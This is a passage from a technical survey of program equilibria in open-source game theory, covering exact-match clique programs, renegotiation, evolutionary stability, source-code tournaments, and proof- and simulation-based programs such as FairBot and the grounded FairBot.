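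DiGiovanni and colleagues observe that earlier research on program games focused on equilibria and did not study how players might fail to coordinate on one. They illustrate such a failure with a game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot; otherwise, both principals get 0. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each.

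Suppose principal 1 expects the other assistant to accept slot 1 if it faces the exact program "always slot 1", and to insist on slot 2 otherwise. Principal 1 then does best by submitting "always slot 1". If principal 2 has the mirror-image expectation, principal 2 does best by submitting "always slot 2". Each program is optimal given its author's beliefs, but the assistants choose different slots and no meeting takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium because it allows players to be wrong about each other's programs.

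### When a mismatch costs more than lost cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two mismatched programs defect, and the players get what they would have got without programs. In other games a mismatch can leave them worse off. Suppose each player can cooperate (C), defect (D) or punish (P), with these payoffs:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, −1 |
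| **Row plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Row plays P** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

Playing P always gives the punisher less than playing D. Once players rule out P, D is better than C, so the only ordinary Nash equilibrium is for both to play D and get 1. But P is the most effective punishment, since a player who faces it can get at most 0. The minimax payoff is therefore 0, and the program from Theorem 2 plays C if the texts match and P if they don't.

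If both players submit this program, they get 3 each and neither wants to switch. If their versions differ by even a space, each program treats the other player as a deviator. Both play P, and the players get −2 each, which is 3 less than in the ordinary equilibrium.

Let m be the probability that the texts match. A player who submits a punishing program gets 3 if they match and −2 if they don't, so the expected payoff is 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2. This exceeds 1, the payoff when both players simply defect, only if m is above 0.6. But if a player expects the other to submit a punishing program, always defecting would yield 0, because the other program would play P. Submitting a punishing program is therefore the better reply whenever m is above 0.4. With two equally likely texts, m is 0.5 and each player gets 0.5 on average. Neither gains by switching alone, although each would get 1 if both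 simply defected.

A milder program plays D instead of P when the texts differ. A single deviator then gets at most 1, still less than 3, so running two copies is still an equilibrium. The expected payoff becomes 3m + 1(1 − m) = 1 + 2m, which is never below 1. But both players should use the same fallback, because if one falls back on D and the other on P, they get 0 and −1 respectively.

Milder punishment supports fewer outcomes. Suppose player 1 always plays C, and player 2 plays C a quarter of the time and D otherwise. On average, player 1 gets 0.75 and player 2 gets 3.75. This is an equilibrium if the programs punish with P, because player 1 would get at most 0 by switching, but not if they punish with D, because player 1 could then get 1 by submitting a program that always defects. A program that falls back on an ordinary equilibrium can support only outcomes that give every player at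 least their payoff in that equilibrium. Players who care mainly about full cooperation lose nothing by using the milder punishment, and it does them less harm if a stray space makes their programs differ.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose another kind of fallback, which they call renegotiation. Each program contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. If both players submit programs of this kind, each program does the following:

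1. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
2. Apply both players' improvement rules to that outcome.
3. If the rules give the same result, play one's part in it. Otherwise, play the default action.

In the meeting game, both players could use a rule that turns any pair of different slots into slot 3. Even if their defaults were still "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", they would meet and each get a payoff of 1.

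DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, players never expect to lose by using some form of renegotiation, even though being willing to renegotiate might seem to weaken their bargaining position. The main assumption is that players are certain nobody will punish them for this willingness. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. (An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off.) In the meeting game, this guaranteed minimum is 1.

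Renegotiation still requires the programs to match in part. Each program has to detect that the other follows the same template, and DiGiovanni and colleagues list among their idealised assumptions that programs can check this from the text. The players' default programs can differ completely, but their templates must be compatible and their rules must give the same improvement.

### Why cliques do not merge one at a time

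Suppose one clique uses exact-match program A, another uses B, and all their members would gain if the two cliques cooperated. If A's author adds B to a list of accepted texts, the text of A changes. The new program, A′, cooperates with B, but B doesn't cooperate with A′ because it accepts only exact copies of itself.

If B's author responds by accepting A′, the same thing happens in reverse:

| Latest change | Player 1's program accepts | Player 2's program accepts | Payoffs |
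|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 adds B | A′ and B | B | 0, 3 |
| Player 2 adds A′ | A′ and B | B′ and A′ | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 adds B′ | A″ and B′ | B′ and A′ | 0, 3 |

The player who made the latest change gets 0, because the other program's list contains only an earlier version of that player's text. If both players make their first change at the same time, A′ accepts B but not B′, and B′ accepts A but not A′, so both programs defect. Player 1 also loses the cooperation of the original clique, since copies of A defect against A′.

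Howard describes a case in which listing another program does help. A program on a fast computer always has time to compute how a slower program will act, and then takes the same action. An author with a slow computer can write a program that stores the fast program's listing as data and cooperates with it. The fast program computes that the slow one will cooperate, so it cooperates too. If several authors use this method, each of their programs cooperates with the fast program and with its own copies, but they defect against one another.

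### Writing the programs together

Two authors can make different programs that accept each other if they write them together. They can't store each program's full text inside the other, because each text would then have to be longer than the other. Instead, they can use the method that lets one program recognise itself, extended to two programs. *loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Kleene's recursion theorem allows mutual reference as well as self-reference.

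Howard mentioned such a pair, P and Q, without writing it out. One way to construct it is as follows:

1. Write the instructions for each program. Call them p and q.
2. Make a stored passage S that consists of p in quotation marks followed by q in quotation marks.
3. Let P be p followed by S, and let Q be q followed by S.
4. When P runs, it takes q from the stored passage and adds S. This gives the full text of Q, which P compares with the opponent's text. Q rebuilds the text of P in the same way.

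P can rebuild S by putting p and q back in quotation marks, just as Howard's BASIC program rebuilds its own DATA lines.

Rubinstein sets essentially this task as an exercise, in which the reader must construct two machines that each give one answer when facing the other and a different answer when facing anything else. Such pairs matter when the agreed outcome requires the two players to use different machines.

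The instructions p and q can differ in spacing, variable names or even programming language, because P compares Q's text without running it. The authors can also let each program accept both texts, so that P and Q cooperate with their own copies and with each other. The method works for a group of any size, but the programs get longer as the group grows. If each set of instructions has 250 characters, each program in a group of m members has about 250(m + 1) characters, or about 25,000 for a group of 100.

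A joint construction requires more trust than an exact copy. Someone who submits a copy of M knows that the other copy will respond the same way. P's author has to check that q cooperates with P, because P will cooperate with Q whatever q does. If q contains a hidden instruction to defect, P's author gets 0.

The group also can't admit a new member without changing every existing one. To add a program R with instructions r, the authors must add r to the passage stored in every member, so P and Q become P′ and Q′. If only P's author updates, both programs defect, because P′ accepts Q′ but not Q, and Q accepts P but not P′. P's author could make P′ accept the old Q during the changeover, but Q would still defect, so P's author would get 0 instead of 1.

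Correcting a mistake causes the same difficulty. A change to p alters the stored passage, so Q's author has to submit a new text even though q is unchanged. Suppose each of twenty authors independently installs an update on time with probability 0.95. Any two of them have the same version with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, but all twenty have the new version with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36.

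## Exact-match programs in populations and tournaments

The payoffs so far come from single matches between authors who choose their own programs' texts. A program in a tournament meets many opponents. In an evolving population, programs that earn higher payoffs leave more copies, so one text can spread without authors agreeing to use it.

### Howard's tournament

Howard imagined a tournament between five always-defect programs and five copies of one exact-match program, in which every player meets every other player once. Each defector earns 1 point in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each exact-match program earns 1 point in each of its five matches against defectors and 2 points in each of its four matches against copies of itself, for a total of 13.

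This result depends on all five exact-match programs having the same text. If their authors format them differently, the programs fall into separate cliques. With built-in self-reference, the scores are:

| How the five exact-match programs divide | Their scores | Each defector's score |
|---|---|---|
| One clique of 5 | 13 each | 9 |
| A clique of 4 and a single program | 12 each, and 9 | 9 |
| Two cliques of 2 and a single program | 10 each, and 9 | 9 |
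| Five single programs | 9 each | 9 |

An exact-match program with m copies in the tournament, counting itself, scores m − 1 points more than a defector. If one of five authors with identical programs adds a space to theirs, that author loses 4 points and the other four lose 1 each. If all five texts differ, the exact-match programs do no better than the defectors.

A careless edit lowers its author's score even more when the program uses quoted self-reference. Suppose one author changes an instruction but not the stored description. The edited program cooperates with the four originals, which all defect against it, so it scores only 5. Each original scores 14, one more than if all five texts had matched.

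Cliques that defect against each other can still gain some cooperation if several of them recognise the text of another program. One example is Howard's program for a fast computer, which copies the action it predicts for each slower program. Suppose a tournament has two copies of it and four pairs of slower programs, each pair with its own text. Each fast program cooperates in all nine of its matches and scores 18. Each slower program cooperates only with its twin and the two fast programs, and scores 12. Howard likewise concludes that the fast programs do best in such a population.

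### Evolutionary stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. As Nakayama defines it, a strategy x is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions:

1. Two players who both use x are in equilibrium.
2. If another strategy y does as well against x as x itself does, then x does better against y than y does against itself.

The second condition stops y from spreading. While y is rare, its users mostly meet x and do as well as everyone else. As y becomes more common, its users meet each other more often and fall behind users of x.

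An exact-match program meets both conditions. The second never applies, because a copy earns 2 against it and any other program earns at most 1. An always-defect program fails the second condition, because an exact-match program earns 1 against it, as much as another defector would, but two exact-match programs earn 2 each. Of the always-cooperate, always-defect and exact-match programs that Nakayama compares, only the exact-match program is evolutionarily stable.

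A kin-recognising program needs a different definition, because its relatives do just as well as it does. Nakayama therefore applies the test to a whole family of programs. All members must earn the same payoff against each other, every pair must be in equilibrium, and the second condition must hold for every program outside the family. Kin-recognising programs pass, since an outsider earns at most 1 against any member of the family. One relative can replace another by chance, but the programs still cooperate.

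Self-sacrificing programs aren't stable when the program they benefit is present. Let z be a program that cooperates with x while x defects against it. Two copies of z defect against each other and earn 1 each, but a player who switches from z to x earns 3. Nakayama concludes that such altruism would die out, and suggests that this is why one-sided sacrifice is rare in real life. The conclusion about programs follows from the payoffs, but the explanation of real life is only an analogy.

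### How a rare text spreads

Nakayama also infers from stability that mutual cooperation will prevail in the population. But stability only explains why a common text stays common, not how a new text, which starts out rare, would become common.

Consider a large population in which programs meet at random and leave copies in proportion to their average payoff. Suppose a share p of the programs are copies of one exact-match program and the rest always defect. The exact-match programs earn 1 + p on average and the defectors earn 1. The exact-match programs do better, but their advantage is tiny when they are rare:

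| Starting share of exact-match programs | Average payoff at the start | Generations needed to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 | About 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.001 | About 1,000 |

A single exact-match program has no advantage, because it has no copy to cooperate with. It first has to produce a second copy by chance.

A rival clique has a harder time spreading. Suppose nearly everyone submits exact-match program A, and a share p submits exact-match program B. B's members earn 1 + p and A's members earn 2 − p, so B grows only if it already has more than half the population. Even if B's members earned 3 from each other instead of 2, B would need more than a third. Howard expected a small group of invaders to die out within a few generations, which is consistent with these payoffs. A rare invader earns about half as much as the established clique,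 so its share roughly halves each generation, falling from 1% to below 0.01% in seven generations.

When several cliques grow among defectors, the largest one wins. Suppose three cliques make up 30%, 25% and 20% of the population, and the other 25% are defectors. The cliques earn 1.30, 1.25 and 1.20, and the population average is about 1.19. All three grow at first, at the defectors' expense, but the largest always earns the most, so it eventually replaces the others. Selection can therefore settle on one text even when independent authors could not. The winning text only has to be more common at the start, not better than the others, and a text that appears early has more time to become common.

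Clustering helps a new clique against defectors but not against an established clique. Suppose every program plays a fifth of its matches against its own type and the rest at random. A rare exact-match program among defectors then earns about 1.2, while the defectors earn 1. A rare rival to an established clique also earns about 1.2, but the clique's members earn about 2.

In small populations, chance matters more. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, model this with a Moran process, which keeps the size of the population fixed. At each step, one program reproduces, with a probability proportional to its total payoff against the others. The new copy replaces a program picked at random. Eventually one type takes over. The standard formula for this process gives the chance that a single newcomer does so:

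| Newcomer | Established program | Population of 10 | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program that earns the same as the others | Any | 10% | 1% |
| Exact-match | Always-defect | 20% | 7% |
| Always-defect | Exact-match | 0.9% | Less than 1 in a million |
| A different exact-match program | Exact-match | 3% | Less than 1 in a million |

The exact-match program is much more likely to replace defectors than to be replaced by them. In a population of 10, a rival clique can take over by luck, but in a population of 100 this almost never happens.

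### Copying errors in a population

These calculations assume perfect copying. Now suppose that only a share Q of new copies are exact. Suppose also that the errors are harmless in themselves, and that each one produces a different exact-match program with no copies of its own. If a share p of the population has the original text, the share in the next generation is

p × (1 + p) × Q / (1 + p²).

The clique can persist only if Q is at least 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. Above this level, a clique that starts as the whole population loses some members to errors in each generation but replaces them because its members earn more.

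For a text of 500 characters, the results are:

| Error rate per character | Exact copies | Share of the population the clique keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% |

An exact-match clique can persist only if copying introduces no more than about one error per 2,700 characters. At one error per 1,000 characters, a clique that starts as the whole population falls below 2% of it within ten generations. This is consistent with the result that exact-match programs are evolutionarily stable, because selection still acts against every altered copy. The clique shrinks because copying produces altered copies faster than selection removes them. A program that normalised both texts before comparing them would keep its harmlessly altered copies in the clique.

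### The argument from drift

There is an evolutionary argument for the strictness of exact-match programs. A fair-minded program cooperates whenever it can establish that its opponent will cooperate with it. In a population of fair-minded programs, an unconditional cooperator earns 2 in every match, just as they do. Selection doesn't act against it, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. In a clique of exact-match programs, an unconditional cooperator meets defection and earns 0, so unconditional cooperators can't accumulate.

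Tit-for-tat has the same weakness in the repeated game. Howard called it evolutionarily stable and said that the exact-match program solves the one-shot game in the same sense. But unconditional cooperators do just as well as tit-for-tat players in a population of the latter, so the exact-match program is stable in a stricter sense than tit-for-tat.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population with eight kinds of program, including DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. From every random starting population they tried, the programs ended up cooperating fully. In some runs only DupocBot survived. In most, it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and with a program that cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with unconditional cooperators. All three earned the same, so selection did not favour any of them. Defectors could invade a population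 consisting only of unconditional cooperators, but no program in the set could earn more than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

The simulations don't test the second half, the collapse into defection, because they have no random drift or new mutations. Under the standard payoffs, if a share c of the population always cooperates and the rest are fair-minded, a rare defector earns 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c. Everyone else earns about 2, so defectors can spread only if unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population.

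Even then, the fair-minded programs recover. They earn 1 against a defector, while a cooperator earns 0. If defectors have a share d and fair-minded programs a share f, the fair-minded programs earn 2 − d, which is never less than the population average of 2 − d − fd, so selection never reduces their share. For example, in a population that starts with 30% fair-minded programs, 69% cooperators and 1% defectors, the defectors peak at about 22.5% after 23 generations and then die out, leaving about 79% fair-minded programs and 21% cooperators.

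Defection can win permanently only after chance eliminates the fair-minded programs. This is plausible in a small population where new types rarely appear. In the Moran process, a single cooperator has a 1% chance of taking over a population of 100 fair-minded programs, and defectors can then spread freely. In a large population where new defectors keep appearing, cooperators would have difficulty becoming that common, because each defector lowers their payoff more than it lowers that of the fair-minded programs.

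An exact-match program can also take advantage of drift. If it replaces the 1% of defectors in the example above, it exploits the cooperators as the defectors did, but also earns 2 from its own copies. By the time the cooperators become scarce, it outnumbers the fair-minded programs, and it then takes over. The population ends up cooperating again, but its members now cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

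Exact matching therefore protects a clique from unconditional cooperators and the defectors that would follow them, but it also makes members defect against copies with harmless errors. It is most useful when copying is nearly perfect and the population is small enough for drift to matter.

### Recognising a twin by its moves

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which programs could remember an opponent's earlier moves but could not read its text. Matches lasted 200 rounds in the first tournament and a random number of rounds, with a median of 200, in the second. Each program also played a copy of itself. According to Howard, a program by J. Graaskamp tried to recognise its copy from the first 56 moves and adjusted its play accordingly.

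According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), only a report survives from Axelrod's first tournament. The Fortran programs from the second survive, but the final code that ran the tournament does not. Researchers have now restored the programs to run with modern software.

Recognition by moves differs from exact matching in three ways. It takes several rounds, so it can't work in a one-shot game. It ignores edits that don't affect how a program plays, such as extra spaces. It also lets an opponent imitate the expected moves and defect afterwards, which is impossible when the test covers the whole text. Nakayama compares the exact-match program to the economist Arthur Robson's "secret handshake" mutant, which recognises its own kind by a signal, and mentions Robson's "sucker punch" mutant as an example of cheating.

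Knight and colleagues found that such handshakes can evolve without anyone designing them. They compared 164 strategies for the repeated game in populations of 2 to 14, with matches of 200 rounds. Three were finite state machines, programs that move between a fixed number of states depending on the opponent's last move. An evolutionary algorithm had trained them to take over populations split equally between themselves and an opponent.

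Two of the three machines developed a handshake. The first, TF1, cooperates twice and then defects, and after that cooperates only if its opponent has done the same. The second, TF2, cooperates once and defects twice when it meets a copy of itself, then cooperates from then on. With the standard payoffs, two copies of TF1 lose 1 point each to the handshake over 200 rounds, and two copies of TF2 lose 2 each.

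The handshakes worked much better for keeping invaders out than for invading. The table shows average results for populations of 14. Collective Strategy is an older program whose designers built in a handshake. Evolved FSM 16 is a finite-state machine that was trained to score highly in tournaments and has no apparent handshake.

| Strategy | Handshake | Chance of resisting a single invader |
|---|---|---|
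| Collective Strategy | Designed | 99.8% |
| TF1 | Evolved | 99.7% |
| TF2 | Evolved | 99.5% |
| TF3, the third trained machine | None | 95.9% |
| A strategy that does as well as its rival | – | 92.9% |

Evolved FSM 16 was the best invader, taking over from a single copy 21% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for a strategy with no advantage. Collective Strategy, TF1 and TF2 were not among the 16 best invaders at this population size. Exact-match programs have the same difficulty entering an established population because a newcomer meets few opponents it recognises.

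A handshake is safer if the program keeps checking its opponent's moves afterwards. Collective Strategy stops cooperating if its opponent defects after the handshake, but a similar strategy called Handshake continues to cooperate. Against its most dangerous invader, Collective Strategy kept control of a population of 14 in 92% of runs, while Handshake did so in 51%.

Knight and colleagues trained only one of the three machines, TF3, with noise, which changed 1% of moves at random. Noise may have made a handshake less useful, since one wrong move can make a copy look like a different program. But TF3 also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Knight and colleagues note that a strategy with an error-correcting handshake can resist invaders well even with noise.

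### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. Three of the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues simulated come from this tournament. The 21 entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to read and run other programs. Each entry played every other entry once and had ten seconds to choose an action.

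Exact matching could not have produced cooperation under the rules. Each person or team could submit only one program, entrants could not copy each other's code, and programs did not play themselves, so an exact-match program would have defected in all 20 of its matches.

Before the contest, one participant suggested that programs cooperate if their first 117 characters matched and otherwise follow their own strategies. Others could have joined without copying a whole program, but an opponent could also have copied the opening and then found a way to defect. One entry tried to recognise itself by a special word in the source code, and after the contest its author invited future entrants to include the word in their programs. Such a word is a green beard, because a program can contain it and still defect.

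The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. But luck strongly affected the scores. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times, which changed the order:

| Entry's behaviour | Original score | Average over 100 further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with the unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
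| Defected against every opponent | 34 | 36.2 |
| Chose at random but usually defected | 39 | 35.0 |
| Tried to recognise itself by a special word | 34 | 34.4 |
| Cooperated or defected with equal probability (two entries) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |

The program that waited nine seconds could make an opponent run out of time if the opponent tried to simulate it more than once. The program that defected against everyone came second in the further runs by exploiting cooperative entries. Its result gives a rough idea of how an exact-match program might have done, since an exact-match program would have taken the same actions. However, opponents could read the code and might have responded differently to an exact-match program.

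### Programs written by language models

Exact-match programs have not featured in the main results of recent experiments with language models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs for two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each experiment had ten stages. From the second stage on, each model could see its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. The new programs could read each other's code and played ten rounds against each other.

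The programs used their opponents' code most at the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models then moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to earlier moves. Exact matching is of little use in this design because both models keep rewriting their programs, which makes identical texts unlikely, and because a ten-round game already lets players reward cooperation and punish defection.

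*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs, which puts the focus on what a program does rather than how it is written. Duclaux and colleagues give the exact-match program as an example of a program equilibrium but leave it out of their simulations.

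## How programs that use proof or simulation handle the same edits

Exact matching, normalising and kin recognition all examine how the opponent's program is written. A program could instead work out whether the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if so. If two programs do this by running each other, they never finish. FairBot avoids this loop by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and the grounded FairBot avoids it by occasionally cooperating without running the opponent.

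### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. Barasz and colleagues published FairBot in 2014, building on an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Duclaux and colleagues simulated the same program under its later name, DupocBot.

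FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit the rule. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

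1. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this.
2. By Löb's theorem, the axioms also prove P.
3. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

This argument works even if the two programs' texts differ. One FairBot can have an extra space or different variable names, or be written in C++ while the other is in Python. The two can even use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything in some shared system that supports the argument. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent and another that assumes it is inconsistent.

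Adding a space to a FairBot with built-in self-reference changes the function it computes. For example, if an opponent cooperates only with the original FairBot's exact text, the original cooperates with that opponent and the edited version defects. The two versions still cooperate with each other, so their players get 2 each.

FairBot can also still cooperate if it uses quoted self-reference and a programmer edits it but forgets to update the stored description. The edited program looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with the original FairBot. Barasz and colleagues study such a program, which they call JustBot. It cooperates with the original and with its own copies, and the original cooperates with it. The same mistake in Howard's program gave its author 0, but JustBot's player gets 0 only against unusual opponents, such as one that cooperates with the original FairBot's exact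 text and defects against everything else.

FairBot doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because it never decides whether two programs compute the same function. It only searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. So it sometimes defects against a program that would have cooperated if FairBot had cooperated.

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which can let them become common by drift. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an always-defect program. An always-cooperate program fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. PrudentBot needs a test of this kind because FairBot and an always-cooperate program both provably cooperate with it, so it couldn't tell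 them apart if it only considered their actions towards itself.

Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting unconditional cooperators is not always wise. The other player might choose at random between submitting an always-cooperate program and submitting one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the always-cooperate program. A player who submits PrudentBot instead of FairBot gains 1 against the always-cooperate program but loses 1 against the other.

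### The grounded FairBot

Oesterheld proposed the grounded FairBot in 2018. It uses a small probability ε, such as 0.05:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent on my text, and copy its action
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05:

1. Player 1's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise, it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated program also cooperates immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs player 1's program, and so on.
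3. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of ending it, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations.
4. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that action.

Both programs therefore always cooperate. Extra spaces and new variable names make no difference, because each program uses only the action that the other outputs. The players can also choose different values of ε, and the chain still ends even if only one value is above 0.

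Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit-for-tat, and like tit-for-tat it loses slightly to a defector. Against it, an always-defect program earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε, while the grounded FairBot averages 1 − ε. With the standard payoffs, two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2.

### Cooperating according to a measured difference

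In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program sees only a number that indicates how differently the two programs make decisions. In a simple example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number is no higher. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Two programs with a threshold of 1 always cooperate. If player 2 chooses 0.9 instead, player 1's program cooperates 90% of the time and player 2's 80%, so a small difference doesn't end cooperation. On average, player 1 gets 1.7 and player 2 gets 2. Every cooperative equilibrium in this example still requires equal thresholds, so the players have to agree on a number.

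The same paper tested neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma. The researchers first trained each network separately to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. They then trained pairs of networks against each other, and 26 of 28 pairs partly cooperated. Without the first stage, pairs generally defected. Language models may be less predictable, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that they vary drastically in how they respond to information about similarity.

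### The same tests for each program

The table shows how each program does against edited copies of itself and against other opponents. The first payoff in each cell belongs to the program named at the top of the column. The exact-match program uses built-in self-reference, the grounded FairBot has ε = 0.05, and the threshold program has a threshold of 1.

| Opponent | Exact-match | FairBot | PrudentBot | Grounded FairBot | Threshold program |
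|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own copy with an added space** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Own copy with renamed variables** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Another author's program of the same kind** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.7, 2 if its threshold is 0.9 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Always-defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.95, 1.10 | 1, 1 |
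| **Exact-match** | 2, 2 if the texts are identical, otherwise 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.95, 1.10 | Depends on the measure |

The threshold program's results assume that the measure ignores spacing and names, and that it rates unconditional programs as very different.

An exact-match program defects against all the alternatives because none has the same text. Among the opponents in the table, it does better than PrudentBot only against exact copies of itself.

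### Proof search and running time

An exact-match program needs only one comparison per character, while the alternatives can require far more computation. FairBot as defined above is not strictly a program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is provable. A practical version checks all proofs up to a fixed length. Critch showed that two such versions still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the computation could take too long to be practical.

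The opponent's program may also be hard to reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. A grounded FairBot can simply run the network, but it takes longer as ε gets smaller:

| ε | Average number of simulations | Chance of more than 100 simulations | Always-defect program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.002% | 1.20 |
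| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 36% | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 90% | 1.002 |

Under Howard's rule that every program must answer within a fixed time, grounded FairBots would therefore sometimes time out. If the rules stopped a program after 100 simulations and counted this as defection, two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01 would each defect 36% of the time. Their players would get about 1.64 each instead of 2. A larger ε makes timeouts rarer but gives defectors a higher payoff.

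Without a time limit, a grounded FairBot may never finish if its opponent runs forever. Adding a limit can end cooperation, though. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies its action, but defects if time runs out. BudgetBot would cooperate with a grounded FairBot only if the chain of simulations finished in time.

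In the interview, Filan suggested that a grounded FairBot could first check whether the opponent's text is identical to its own, and cooperate immediately if it is. Exact copies would then avoid the long chain of simulations, and copies with an extra space would still cooperate after running it.

### More than two players

With three players, a grounded FairBot that simulates both opponents starts two simulations, and each of these can start two more. With ε = 0.05, the expected number of simulations is 1.9 at the first level and 3.61 at the second, and it grows without limit at deeper levels. The process ends only about 5% of the time.

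The program could simulate one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone. The method fails in the earlier game where player 1 punishes by moving 3 between players 2 and 3. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees it defect, the program can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

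Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program cooperates without simulating anyone if the first number is below ε. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, giving them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulation therefore ends by the time it reaches the first number below ε. The average running time is finite if the programs save results instead of repeating simulations. If ε is small enough, these programs can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their minimax payoff, including outcomes that require a shared coin toss.

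Without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation support fewer outcomes than exact-match programs. In an example from the same paper, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If one pirate defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if both of the others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.

Tennenholtz's program from Theorem 2 can sustain full cooperation here. If one pirate submits a different text, both other programs detect it and hire a lawyer. When programs instead simulate the deviator with separate random numbers, it may defect in one simulation and cooperate in the other, so sometimes only one program hires a lawyer. A pirate whose program defects three-quarters of the time can then get more than 10 on average. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain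 full cooperation in this game.

### What independent authors still have to agree on

Two people who write exact-match programs must agree on every character for the programs to cooperate. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that if they write more robust programs, they don't even need to choose the same kind. He considers four kinds: FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. With suitable settings, any two of these programs cooperate and are in equilibrium.

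For example, a grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's action, so it always cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot can therefore prove by Löb's theorem that the grounded FairBot cooperates, just as it can with a copy of itself, and both cooperate.

A grounded FairBot cooperates with an always-defect program with probability ε. The original PrudentBot therefore can't prove that the grounded FairBot defects against that program, and so defects against the grounded FairBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against an always-defect program with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with a grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. It still defects if its author chooses θ = 0.99 and the grounded FairBot's author chooses ε = 0.05, although both settings seem reasonable. PrudentBot's author then gets 1.10 and the other author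 gets 0.95.

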